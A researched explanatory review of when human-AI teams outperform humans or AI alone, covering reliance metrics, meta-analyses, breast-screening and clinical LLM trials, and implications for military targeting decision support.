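# Human-AI team performance and whether it carries over to high-stakes military decisions

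## What does it mean for a human-AI team to perform better?

A human-AI team is one or more people and an AI system that together produce a decision or a piece of work. One example is a radiologist reading a scan with software that marks suspicious spots. Another is an army analyst using software that labels a shape in a drone image as a truck or a tank. The AI is usually a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options and leaves the decision to a person. People already use such systems in medicine and aviation, and *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes how Israel, Ukraine and the United States use them in war.

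It is hard to tell from the research whether armed forces gain from human-AI teams, because most studies tested people outside the military on non-military tasks. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments on how people take AI advice and found that 20 of them used lay users or crowd workers. Studies also use "better" for different comparisons, which adds to the difficulty.

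### Three comparisons

Evaluating a human-AI team requires scores for the human alone, the AI alone and the team. Comparing the team with the human shows whether the AI helps its user, and comparing the team with the AI shows whether the user adds anything to what the AI does alone. Comparing the human with the AI shows which is better alone, but not how well they will do together.

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, defines augmentation as the team doing better than the human alone, and synergy as the team doing better than both the human alone and the AI alone. Many other papers call synergy "complementarity".

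In one experiment, people used the same interface and an equally accurate AI on several tasks, but only some tasks produced synergy, meaning that the team did better than either people or the AI alone. When classifying images of birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 90%, which is synergy. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73%, and people with the AI 69%. This is only augmentation, because the team did better than people alone but worse than the AI alone.

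A trial of the hotel task that compared only people without the AI and people with it would show a gain of 14 points. The gain is real, but the AI alone would have scored 4 points higher than people using it. The trial could not reveal this, however many participants it had, because it would not measure the AI working alone on the same cases.

Augmentation is still the right test in some settings, and Vaccaro and colleagues point to those where law, ethics or safety rule out full automation. The use of force is an obvious candidate. Kahn and colleagues note that some militaries, including the US military, have policies to ensure human oversight of it. A commander who is not allowed to hand the decision to an AI mainly wants to know whether the staff do better with the tool than without it. Comparing the team with the AI alone is still useful, because it measures how much human control raises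 or lowers accuracy.

### Where a team's accuracy comes from

Take a task with two possible answers, such as whether a vehicle is hostile. The person answers first, then sees the AI's advice, then answers again. Every case falls into one of four groups: both were right at the start, only the AI was right, only the human was right, or neither was. If the two agree, assume that the answer stands. The team's score then depends on what the person does when they disagree, and two rates describe that. The switch rate is how often people who were wrong change their answer after correct advice. The hold rate is how often people who were right keep their answer after wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, defined both measures, under the names "relative AI reliance" and "relative self-reliance". Together they give an accuracy identity:

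team accuracy = both right + (only AI right × switch rate) + (only human right × hold rate)

In a hypothetical set of cases, both the human and the AI are right in 70%, only the AI is right in 18%, only the human in 10%, and neither in 2%. The human alone scores 70 + 10 = 80%, and the AI alone scores 70 + 18 = 88%. The team's score depends on how the human uses the AI's advice.

| The person... | Switch rate | Hold rate | Team accuracy | Result |
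|---|---|---|---|---|
| ignores all advice | 0% | 100% | 80% | same as the human alone |
| follows all advice | 100% | 0% | 88% | same as the AI alone |
| is cautious | 50% | 80% | 70 + 9 + 8 = 87% | augmentation without synergy |
| is receptive | 90% | 60% | 70 + 16.2 + 6 = 92.2% | synergy |
| never errs in a disagreement | 100% | 100% | 98% | the ceiling |

The bottom row describes perfect appropriate reliance, which means following the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. When reliance is imperfect, the team beats the AI only if the person corrects more of the AI's mistakes than they introduce by rejecting its correct advice. The cautious user corrects mistakes in 8% of cases but introduces errors in 9%, while the receptive user corrects mistakes in 6% and introduces errors in 1.8%.

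The more accurate an AI is, the fewer of its recommendations a person can override without becoming less accurate than the AI alone. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, derived a limit that holds however good the person's judgement is. If the AI is right in 88% of cases, only 12% of its recommendations are wrong, so anyone who overrides more than 24% of all recommendations must reject more correct ones than wrong ones. In general, a person who follows less than (2 × AI accuracy − 100%) of the recommendations will be less accurate than the AI.

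Synergy also requires some ability to tell good advice from bad. A person who accepts a fixed fraction of contrary advice, right or wrong, will always score somewhere between the human alone and the AI alone (84% in the example, if the fraction is one half). People can come close to this. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, on a sample chosen so that the AI was right half the time. In the group that received advice without explanations, the switch rate was 29.6% and the hold rate 71.9%, so participants accepted wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as right advice. Schemmer and colleagues took the high hold rate as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice, but it looks more like a general reluctance to change one's mind. The group's accuracy fell from 55.5% before the advice to 53.9% after it.

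Accuracy can also rise without any improvement in judgement. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) compared four conditions in an experiment with an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Participants' final decisions were correct on 61.7% of trials in the lowest-scoring condition and 66.9% in the highest. However, they correctly overrode the AI on only 8.9% of trials in the highest-scoring condition, compared with 10.9% in the lowest. Their accuracy was higher mostly because they agreed with the AI more often, and it was still well below the AI's own.

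How much a team could gain depends on how much the partners' mistakes differ. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) measured this on 3,957 items, such as whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous or a factual answer was correct. Committees of three people were right on 62.5% of the items, and Anthropic's language model Sonnet was right on 65.3%. Only the committee was right on 12.7%, and only Sonnet on 15.5%. Someone who always picked the right answer when either partner had it would have scored 78.0%.

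*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) compares a team's performance with what it could achieve by optimally combining the information in the human's predictions and the AI's recommendations. This is a fairer benchmark than always choosing correctly between the two, which nobody can do without already knowing the answers.

The identity needs a first answer, which many real decisions don't produce because, as Schoeffer and colleagues point out, people often see the recommendation before they have formed a view. Final accuracy is still the share of cases where they rightly follow the recommendation plus the share where they rightly override it, but an observer can't tell whether the advice persuaded them or they would have agreed anyway. The identity also fails with more than two options, because the team may settle on an answer that neither partner proposed. *Epistemology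 gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) includes this possibility in its account of complementarity. Terms also vary between papers. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) uses "switch rate" for every move to the AI's answer after a disagreement, whether the AI was right or wrong.

### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and trust

Automation bias is over-reliance on automated advice. People make errors of commission when they act on wrong advice, and errors of omission when they fail to act because the system gave no alert. In the identity, a commission error occurs when the person gives up a right first answer, so these errors make up only human right × (1 − hold rate) of all cases. In the example, that is 2% of cases for the cautious user and 4% for the receptive user. The receptive user's team shows more automation bias but is more accurate, because the receptive user also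 accepts far more of the AI's correct answers. A programme that eliminates automation bias may therefore lower accuracy if it also makes people refuse good advice.

Omission errors fit the identity if an alarm's silence counts as advice that nothing is there. An analyst who spots a missile launcher but drops the report because no alert came has abandoned a correct answer. But people who rely on an alarm may stop looking altogether. They then have no correct first answer to abandon, and the loss appears as a smaller share of cases that only the human gets right. An experiment that makes everyone answer before the advice arrives will tend to miss this loss.

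Researchers also disagree about how to classify shared mistakes. If the person and the AI start with the same wrong answer and the person keeps it, an older convention described by Raees and Papangelis counts this as over-reliance. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases, arguing that nobody can observe whether the person relied on the AI or on themselves.

Algorithm aversion is the rejection of algorithmic advice that is as good as or better than the alternative. It lowers the switch rate, and the team loses only AI right × (1 − switch rate), which is 9% of cases for the cautious user and 1.8% for the receptive one. A low switch rate does not prove aversion, since the same person might switch just as rarely with a human adviser. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) makes this comparison, using the term for people who use recommendations from humans more than those from AI. It notes that studies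 have also found the opposite preference, "algorithm appreciation".

Automation bias and algorithm aversion can occur together if they are understood as errors: accepting wrong advice and rejecting correct advice. The hotel-review participants rejected about 70% of the correct advice that contradicted them and still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues argue that strong automation bias rules out algorithm aversion, which may be true if the two are understood as attitudes towards a system.

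Trust is an attitude and reliance is a behaviour, and either can occur without the other. For example, a user short of time may follow a system they distrust. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person trusts a system and how reliable it is on the task at hand. That reliability can be lower when the person and the system disagree. The AI in the invented example is right in 88% of all cases, but it contradicts the person in 28% of cases and is right in only 64% of those (18 of 28). A user who expects it to be right in 88% of disagreements trusts it too much.

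Knowing the correct figure is still not enough for synergy. If all disagreements look alike to the user, the best policy is to follow the AI every time, and the team scores 88%, the same as the AI alone. Schemmer and colleagues likewise argue that when an AI's errors are random, with no pattern that people can detect, people should always rely on whichever partner is better on average. A team can do better than that only if people can recognise the kinds of case in which the AI tends to fail. Methods for improving reliance mostly try to teach or prompt that recognition.

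### What accuracy leaves out

A human-AI team that is no more accurate than before may still be worth having if it is faster or needs fewer people. Kahn and colleagues report that units such as the 18th Airborne Corps used the Maven Smart System, American software that combines sensor data and helps to identify targets, to match the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with twenty people instead of more than two thousand. AI can also add to a person's workload, since checking its suggestions takes attention that the person could have spent on the problem itself. In planning, the benefit may be more options, because a staff that can compare six plans in an afternoon has a wider choice than one that can write two, even if the average plan is no better.

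Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. Suppose two teams each judge 100 vehicles, half of them hostile, and each gets 90 right. One team's ten errors are all misses, where it let a hostile vehicle pass, and the other's are all false alarms, where it marked a civilian vehicle as hostile. Misses put the team's own side in danger, while false alarms may lead it to fire on civilians. To rank the two teams, someone has to decide how many misses are as bad as one false alarm, which no experiment can determine.

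An average can hide a shift from one kind of error to another. In one form of assistance that Shi and colleagues tested, an AI split each question into subtasks and filled in most of the answers for raters to review. Across all tasks, committee accuracy was 64.5% with this assistance and 62.5% without it. On one set of detailed plans for AI agents, however, the assisted committees were more accurate on safe plans but less accurate on unsafe ones (84.9%, compared with 89.7% without assistance), so more dangerous plans got through. The comparison is observational, so the assistance may not account for the whole difference.

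### Where decision support enters military work

Kahn and colleagues list many military uses for decision-support software, including routing forces, allocating supplies, collecting intelligence and deciding which casualties need care first. The four tasks that bear most directly on the use of force are identifying objects, nominating targets, matching weapons to targets and drafting courses of action. In each of these, the software by definition only makes recommendations, and an operator or commander decides.

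In identification, the software labels what a sensor has picked up, and an operator or analyst accepts or rejects the label. This is the military task closest to the yes/no case above. It has a right answer that experimenters can know in advance.

Target nomination software goes further by searching through data and proposing what, or whom, to attack, as the Israeli systems Gospel and Lavender have done in Gaza. A person then decides whether each proposal becomes a target. Commanders decide in advance how confident a system must be before anyone acts on its output, which sets the trade-off between misses and false alarms. Kahn and colleagues think that Lavender's use reflected the confidence levels Israeli commanders had accepted, and they doubt early press reports that operators had only seconds to review its proposals.

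Once there is a target, software can propose which available weapon to use against it, and the responsible officer approves or changes the match. Choosing well requires weighing the chance of success against harm to people nearby and other uses for the weapon, so a count of right answers is a poor measure of match quality.

A course of action is a plan option that states which forces do what, in what order, to meet the commander's intent. Software can draft several options, which the staff revise before the commander chooses one. The accuracy identity can hardly be applied here, because forces carry out only one plan and nobody learns how the rejected ones would have turned out. Evaluators have to rely instead on speed, the number of options and the ratings of experienced officers.

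## How often do human-AI teams beat the better partner alone?

In the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, human-AI teams did better than both the human alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons (44%) from decision tasks scored on accuracy. This count is rough because it treats tiny and large gains the same, and some experiments supplied several comparisons.

### The 2024 meta-analysis

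Vaccaro and colleagues registered their methods in advance and searched for experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They kept only those that reported scores for people alone, the AI alone and the team. Of 5,126 papers, 74 qualified. These covered 106 experiments and yielded 370 effect sizes, because many experiments tested several versions of a system or used several measures.

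Hedges' g puts all the measures on one scale. It is the difference between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores, with a correction for small samples. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If participants' scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of −0.23 means the team scored 2.3 points below its better member.

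On average, human-AI teams did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). They did better than people alone (g = 0.64, 0.53 to 0.74), so the typical team showed augmentation without synergy. The gain over people alone may be somewhat inflated, because smaller experiments reported larger gains, a common sign that disappointing results went unpublished. Vaccaro and colleagues found no such sign in the comparison with the better partner.

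According to MIT Sloan's press release *Humans and AI* (2024), teams "didn't surpass the capabilities of AI systems operating on their own". The data are less clear. The average effect against the AI alone was 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. On average, teams can do better than people and at least as well as the AI, yet still do worse than the better of the two, because the better partner changes from task to task. The human was better in 121 of the 370 comparisons and the AI in the other 249. An organisation does not know which partner to pick until it has measured both on its own task.

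### When the human is the stronger partner

Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for features of the experiments that were associated with better or worse results. The table shows how the team performed on average compared with the better partner alone.

| Type of comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| Human better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
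| Decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
| Choice between two answers | 132 | −0.53 | −0.76 to −0.31 |
| Choice among several categories | 180 | 0.11 | −0.17 to 0.39 |

Team results differ most between tasks where the human was the stronger partner and tasks where the AI was. In the experiment described earlier, the AI was stronger on the hotel reviews and the team did worse than the AI alone, while people were stronger on the birds and the team beat both partners. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust advice about it.

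A simpler reason also follows from the accuracy identity. The cautious user from the earlier example has a switch rate of 50% and a hold rate of 80%. If the human's mistakes are independent of the AI's, only the AI is right on 33% of the reviews and only the human on 15%, so this user would score 68.5%, close to the 69% that participants scored. On the birds, under the same assumption, only the AI is right in 14% of cases and only the human in 22%. The same user would score 83.6%, which is synergy because people alone scored 81%.

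The user in this calculation is no better at judging advice about birds than about reviews, but starts from a better answer, so their reluctance to change it does less harm. But the real participants reached 90% on the birds, which suggests they did judge advice better there, as Vaccaro and colleagues propose.

The advantage of creation tasks, in which people produce something open-ended such as a text or an image, is harder to interpret. The average gain of 0.19 could be due to chance, although the difference from decision tasks is statistically significant (p = 0.006). Vaccaro and colleagues think that creative work combines parts that need human insight with routine parts that an AI can fill in. But the AI systems in these experiments also seem to have been weak at open-ended work. Teams beat the AI alone by 1.07 on creation tasks and by only 0.22 on decision tasks, so the gain on creation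 tasks may partly arise because the human was the stronger partner. Vaccaro and colleagues analysed each feature separately, so their figures cannot separate the effect of the task type from the effect of the human being stronger. The difference between task types matters for a military staff because drafting a course of action is a creation task and identifying a vehicle is a decision task.

Showing the AI's confidence, explaining its advice, or using expert participants made no significant difference on average, although researchers have studied all three heavily. The average was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

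### The same pattern in clinical data

*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) examines seven data sets in which clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's advice and then gave a final answer. The AI was real in the X-ray and colorectal studies and simulated in the other five. Readers can calculate the clinicians' switch and hold rates from the counts.

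| Data set | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Team | Switch rate | Hold rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 16% | 91% |
| Heart ECG | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% | 86% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding | 73% | 83% | 78% | 37% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 34% | 85% |
| Endoscopy, colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 34% | 78% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal | 77% | 73% | 80% | 77% | 64% |
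| Spinal X-ray | 79% | 78% | 88% | 81% | 90% |

The team beat both partners in three of the seven data sets, the same three in which the clinicians were the stronger partner. The colitis team beat both partners and the inflammation team did not, even though clinicians in the two studies accepted correct advice equally often and those in the inflammation study were better at resisting wrong advice.

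A human-AI team can beat a stronger AI only if people's overrides are right more often than wrong. Campagner and colleagues found that overrides did not meet this condition in any of the four data sets that showed no synergy. They call this a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI makes people less likely to correct it.

The counts suggest instead that clinicians in those four data sets lost accuracy mainly by rejecting correct advice. Clinicians who were right resisted wrong advice at least 85% of the time. In the knee study, clinicians who overrode the AI were right 202 times and wrong 238 times, so deferring to it more often would have raised their scores.

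### Reasons for caution about the average

The average is a poor guide to how any particular team will do, because the effects vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues estimate that 97.7% of the variation between effect sizes reflects real differences rather than sampling error. If the true effects follow a normal distribution, their estimates imply that about 42% are above zero and 95% are between roughly −2.4 and 1.9. Removing any single paper leaves the average between −0.28 and −0.19, so it doesn't depend on one odd study.

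The average effect depends on which tasks researchers chose. The AI was the stronger partner in two-thirds of the comparisons. If the AI had been stronger in half and the human in the other half, the effects of −0.54 (AI stronger) and 0.46 (human stronger) would average out close to zero. In the *Peer Review Information* published by Nature Human Behaviour, one referee warned that studies tend to focus on tasks that AI does well. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that the choice of research topics may have biased the result.

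The participants also had little chance to get to know the task or the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) report in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* that the typical study was one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no feedback on which answers were right. An analyst who has used one system for a year may know its weaknesses far better. Of the 370 effect sizes, 164 came from crowdworkers, who do small online jobs for pay. Their average was −0.29, compared with −0.14 for other participants, though this difference is not statistically significant.

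Nearly all the experiments also tested the same arrangement, in which the AI advises and a person makes the final decision. Only three experiments assigned different parts of the work to each partner in advance. Their four effect sizes averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87. In one, by Hemmer and colleagues, the AI classified the images on which its estimated confidence was higher than a person's and passed the rest to people. The team was right 84% of the time, compared with 67% for people alone and 75% for the AI alone. In another, by Lai and colleagues, people edited summaries that an AI had drafted, and the results were slightly worse than the summaries people wrote by themselves. The meta-analysis therefore provides little evidence about dividing the work in advance. Military decision-support systems mostly use the advisory arrangement, which did badly in the experiments.

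The same referee also argued that people stay involved in high-stakes work to catch rare, disastrous errors, and that average accuracy does not measure how well they do this. This objection matters more for the use of force than the previous one. Suppose an AI makes one disastrous error in 1,000 recommendations. A reviewer catches it but also rejects 20 sound recommendations. Accuracy falls from 99.9% to 98.0%, but the review is still worthwhile if the disaster would have done more than 20 times as much harm as a wrong rejection.

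Vaccaro and colleagues responded by recommending measures that weight errors by how much harm they cause. They did not reanalyse the experiments for rare errors, which short experiments were unlikely to reveal. With 30 trials per participant, most people would never see an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases. The objection therefore remains unanswered, but evidence that human reviewers reliably catch such errors is also lacking.

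### Stronger AI since 2023

In the 2024 meta-analysis, teams did better in later studies. The average effect size relative to the better partner alone was −0.56 for studies published in 2020, −0.47 for 2021, 0.01 for 2022 and 0.11 for the first half of 2023. Vaccaro and colleagues called this a possible sign of progress. If the trend had continued, teams using newer AI should by now clearly outperform either partner alone.

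Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the 2024 analysis for generative AI, which includes language models and image generators, using an almost entirely new set of studies. On average, teams again did worse than the better partner alone (average effect −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18) and better than people alone (0.53, interval 0.45 to 0.61). Both intervals overlap with those from 2024, so neither average has clearly changed.

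The new synergy figure comes from only 54 experiments, because nearly 400 others did not measure the AI alone. Leaving out eight outliers brings it to −0.20. AI agents searched for papers, selected them and extracted the data, with little human involvement. The human authors checked samples of 30 papers at each stage. When a second AI agent checked decisions about which full papers to include, it agreed with 83% of them. These checks are too small to rule out errors that affect the average.

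Published experiments also lag behind the technology. *CentaurEval* (2025), a coding study designed to compare developers, an AI coding assistant and the two together, used the models available in July 2025. *AutoAnalysis* includes only peer-reviewed papers, which adds to the delay.

In the newer data, synergy was higher where people and AI handled different parts of the work (p = 0.031). Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a hypothesis to test because they examined many features without correcting for multiple comparisons. On creation tasks, people and generative AI performed about equally well alone. If creation tasks had an advantage in the earlier data partly because people were better than AI at them, that part of the advantage may be disappearing.

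Stronger AI should make synergy rarer on tasks with a fixed right answer. As a system improves and its users stay the same, tasks move from the group where teams gained to the group where they lost. Teams also have less left to gain, since a perfect partner can add only two percentage points to an AI that is right in 98% of cases. Teams may still beat people working without AI by a wider margin than ever.

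Open-ended work has no such ceiling, and people can still add a good deal to it. In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search* (2026), groups of people and AI agents averaged 87.8 on a creative search task, compared with 65.3 for groups of only Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64.1 for groups of only OpenAI's GPT 5.1. Groups that combined the two models averaged 72.8, improving on the Gemini groups by about a third as much as the human-AI groups did.

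## Do doctors working with AI diagnose better?

Radiologists who screen for breast cancer with AI find more cancers than radiologists who work without it. The evidence that language models help doctors diagnose patients is weaker. In the trials that also tested the model alone, it did at least as well as the doctors using it.

### Breast screening in Sweden

In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. The MASAI trial compared this with a system in which AI decided how many radiologists read each mammogram. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to one of the two systems. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results.

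The AI gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. Examinations scored 1 to 9 went to one radiologist, and those scored 10 went to two. The radiologists saw the score and, if it was 8 or higher, the AI's marks on suspicious areas. They then decided whether to call the woman back for further tests. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, radiologists had 44% less reading to do. Having just one radiologist read each examination would have reduced the reading by 50%, so roughly one examination in ten must have gone to two.

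| Outcome | With AI | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Interval cancers are cancers that screening did not detect and that were found before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Sensitivity is the share of cancers that screening detected, and specificity is the share of healthy women it correctly cleared. The first row comes from an earlier analysis of the trial, summarised in *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of how AI affects doctors' reasoning.

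The trial mainly tested whether less reading would lead to more missed cancers. The researchers decided in advance to accept the AI arrangement if they could rule out a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers. The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This is compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so the AI arrangement met the researchers' standard, which is called non-inferiority.

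Lund University nevertheless reports "12 per cent fewer interval cancers", 82 with AI compared with 93 without. The count is correct, but a difference of 11 cancers among about 106,000 women could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues present this only as a description of the data.

The rise in sensitivity is statistically significant (p = 0.031) and comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. Two randomly formed groups of this size should develop about the same number of cancers, but doctors diagnosed about 8.0 per 1,000 in the AI group and 6.8 in the other. Radiologists using AI probably found some cancers that would otherwise have surfaced in a later round, and they may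 also have found some that would never have caused harm (overdiagnosis). Sánchez notes that none of the trial's analyses measured overdiagnosis or deaths from breast cancer.

MASAI is strong evidence of augmentation, because the AI usually worked with one radiologist and the comparison group had two. It cannot show synergy, because it had no group in which the AI read the mammograms alone.

Other studies suggest that AI alone can read mammograms about as well as radiologists. AuntMinnie's *Breast AI comparable to radiologist double reading* reports on a study led by Karin Dembrower of the Karolinska Institute, in which AI alone performed on a par with two radiologists. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested Google's system on 115,973 past mammograms from Britain's National Health Service. The AI caught 54.1% of cancers, compared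 with 43.7% for the first radiologist to read the images, but its specificity was slightly lower (94.3%, compared with 95.2%). When the researchers then ran the system live at 12 sites, without letting it influence care, the new data differed enough from the old that they had to reset its thresholds.

AI and radiologists also miss different cancers, so together they could find more than either would alone. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* looked back at the scores a similar system gave to mammograms of women with cancer. The system's older version gave the top score, 10, to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had detected and rated the rest lower. But it also gave the top score to 45% of the interval cancers, which the radiologists had not detected.

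### Breast screening in Germany

German radiologists also read each mammogram in pairs, and they discuss the case in a conference if either finds it suspicious. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) reports on the PRAIM study, which followed 461,818 women at 12 sites as radiologists began using AI. The software came from Vara, a German company that employed some of the study's authors.

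Vara's software tagged 57% of examinations as normal and left most of the others untagged. For the most suspicious 1.5% it had a "safety net", an alert that appeared only if the radiologist had read the images and judged the examination unsuspicious. The radiologist then looked again at the area the software had marked and accepted or rejected the alert.

Radiologists saw this alert in 2,233 examinations and accepted it in 1,077. Of the women whose alerts they accepted, 204 turned out to have cancer, about 12% of all the cancers found in the AI group. Eisemann and colleagues write that screening would otherwise have missed these cancers, although the second radiologist might have caught some of them. The radiologists' switch rate is unknown because the researchers had not yet established how many of the 1,156 women whose alerts were rejected had cancer. Radiologists also found 20 cancers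 in examinations that the AI had tagged as normal.

After statistical adjustment, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used AI and 5.7 when they didn't, an increase of 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). They called back about as many women in both groups, 37.4 per 1,000 with AI and 38.3 without it.

These figures depend heavily on the adjustment, because PRAIM was an observational study. Radiologists chose for each examination whether to use the AI viewer, and their worklist already showed which examinations the AI had tagged as normal. Some read those in the AI viewer and switched to their usual software for the rest, partly because the AI viewer at first lacked a zoom function that helps with suspicious images. As a result, the group without AI contained a larger share of suspicious cases. Eisemann and colleagues learned of this during data collection and changed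 their planned analysis to correct for the AI's tag and for which radiologists read the images.

Before the correction, the detection rates were 6.4 and 6.0 per 1,000, a difference of only about 8%. The correction also reversed the order of the recall rates. Before it, radiologists had called back 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI and 38.4 without it. A placebo analysis, which should find no effect if the correction works, found a difference of 0.8% (interval −9.9% to 11.6%). This is reassuring, but the correction only distinguishes examinations tagged as normal from all others. If radiologists also chose their software according to how suspicious an untagged image looked, some bias would remain.

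PRAIM also doesn't establish how much the additional cancers matter. More than half were ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form that has not spread into the surrounding tissue and may never do so. The increase in invasive cancers, from 4.8 to 5.2 per 1,000, could be due to chance. Eisemann and colleagues did not yet have data on interval cancers. The study is useful mainly because it suggests that MASAI's gain in detection is not limited to one country or one AI system.

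### Language models and written cases

AI has helped doctors more with detection than with open-ended diagnosis, and Sánchez suggests this may be because detections are easier to check. A radiologist can check a marked spot by looking at it again, but a doctor who asks a language model what is wrong with a patient gets a conclusion with supporting arguments, and checking that can take as much thought as reaching a conclusion unaided. No trial has tested this explanation.

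*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known early trial, which took place in late 2023. Fifty American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases adapted from real patients. All could use their usual reference works, and half could also use OpenAI's GPT-4. Graders who did not know which group an answer came from scored the proposed diagnoses, the evidence for and against each, and the next steps.

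In this trial, doctors using GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, compared with 74% for doctors without it, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

That comparison was somewhat unfair to the physicians. The researchers had refined the instructions they gave GPT-4 when it worked alone, whereas many of the physicians had little experience with such models. Some physicians may have got worse advice from GPT-4 than the researchers did, and others may have rejected good advice. The trial did not measure how much each problem contributed to the gap.

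Goh and colleagues then tested decisions about patient care, such as which tests to order and which treatment to start. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked on five written cases that revealed information in stages. Physicians with GPT-4 scored 43.0% on average and those without it scored 35.7%. After adjustment the difference was 6.5 points (interval 2.7 to 10.2), which is clear augmentation. GPT-4 alone scored 43.7%, so there was no sign of synergy, although the interval for the difference between GPT-4 alone and physicians using it extended several points either way.

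The gain may partly reflect how the graders awarded points. They didn't deduct points for wrong answers, and longer answers tended to score higher. When the researchers adjusted for length, the gain fell to 3.7 points. Physicians with GPT-4 also took about two minutes longer per case. In a clinic, an unnecessary test or a harmful drug can hurt the patient, and the trial found little change in the likelihood of harm. Graders judged 4.2% of answers written with GPT-4 highly likely to cause harm, compared with 2.9% of the others, but rated fewer of them medium (8.5%, compared with 11.4%).

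*From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a better way of working with AI would help clinicians, using the six diagnostic cases from the first trial. The researchers gave GPT-4 standing instructions to analyse each case, compare its conclusions with the clinician's, point out where the two disagreed and criticise each diagnosis. Of the 70 clinicians, 27 saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other 43 answered first and could revise their answers after seeing the AI's.

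Clinicians scored 75% without AI, 85% when the AI went first, and 82% when it went second. The difference between 85% and 82% could be due to chance. The AI alone scored 87% according to the paper's results, but 90% according to its abstract. Neither group of assisted clinicians scored significantly differently from the AI alone.

There was no separate group without AI, so the 75% comes from the first answers of the clinicians who saw the AI second. Comparing 75% with 82% compares the same clinicians before and after they saw the AI, when they also got a second look at each case. The comparison between 75% and 85% is stronger because it is between two randomly assigned groups.

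Everett and colleagues credit their design for the improvement over the first trial, since the cases were the same and GPT-4 alone scored about as high in both. But about 39% of their participants used generative AI at least weekly, compared with 16% in the first trial, so greater familiarity with AI could also explain the improvement. Separating the two explanations would require a trial that randomly assigns clinicians to the ordinary chatbot or the custom version.

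On the final diagnosis and next steps, clinicians who saw the AI's answers after giving their own improved their score in 36% of cases and lowered it in 8%. The clinicians' answers also influenced the AI, even though Everett and colleagues had told it to ignore them. In a sample of cases, its list contained all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, compared with 3% when it answered first. An AI that repeats its partner's view is less likely to catch the partner's mistakes, so giving it the clinician's answers first may reduce the potential for synergy.

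### Newer models on their own

GPT-4 is now an old model, and *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) shows how much a later model, OpenAI's o1, improved on it. The study tested o1 on 76 real patients from an emergency department in Boston. The model and two senior physicians each proposed diagnoses from the text of the medical record at three points in the patient's stay. Two other physicians graded the lists and could rarely tell which came from the AI.

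At triage, when staff knew least about the patient, o1 named the correct diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, compared with 55.3% and 50.0% for the two physicians. By the time the patient was admitted to a ward, o1 did so in 81.6% of cases and the physicians in 78.9% and 69.7%, so o1's lead over the better physician had shrunk from about 12 percentage points to about 3.

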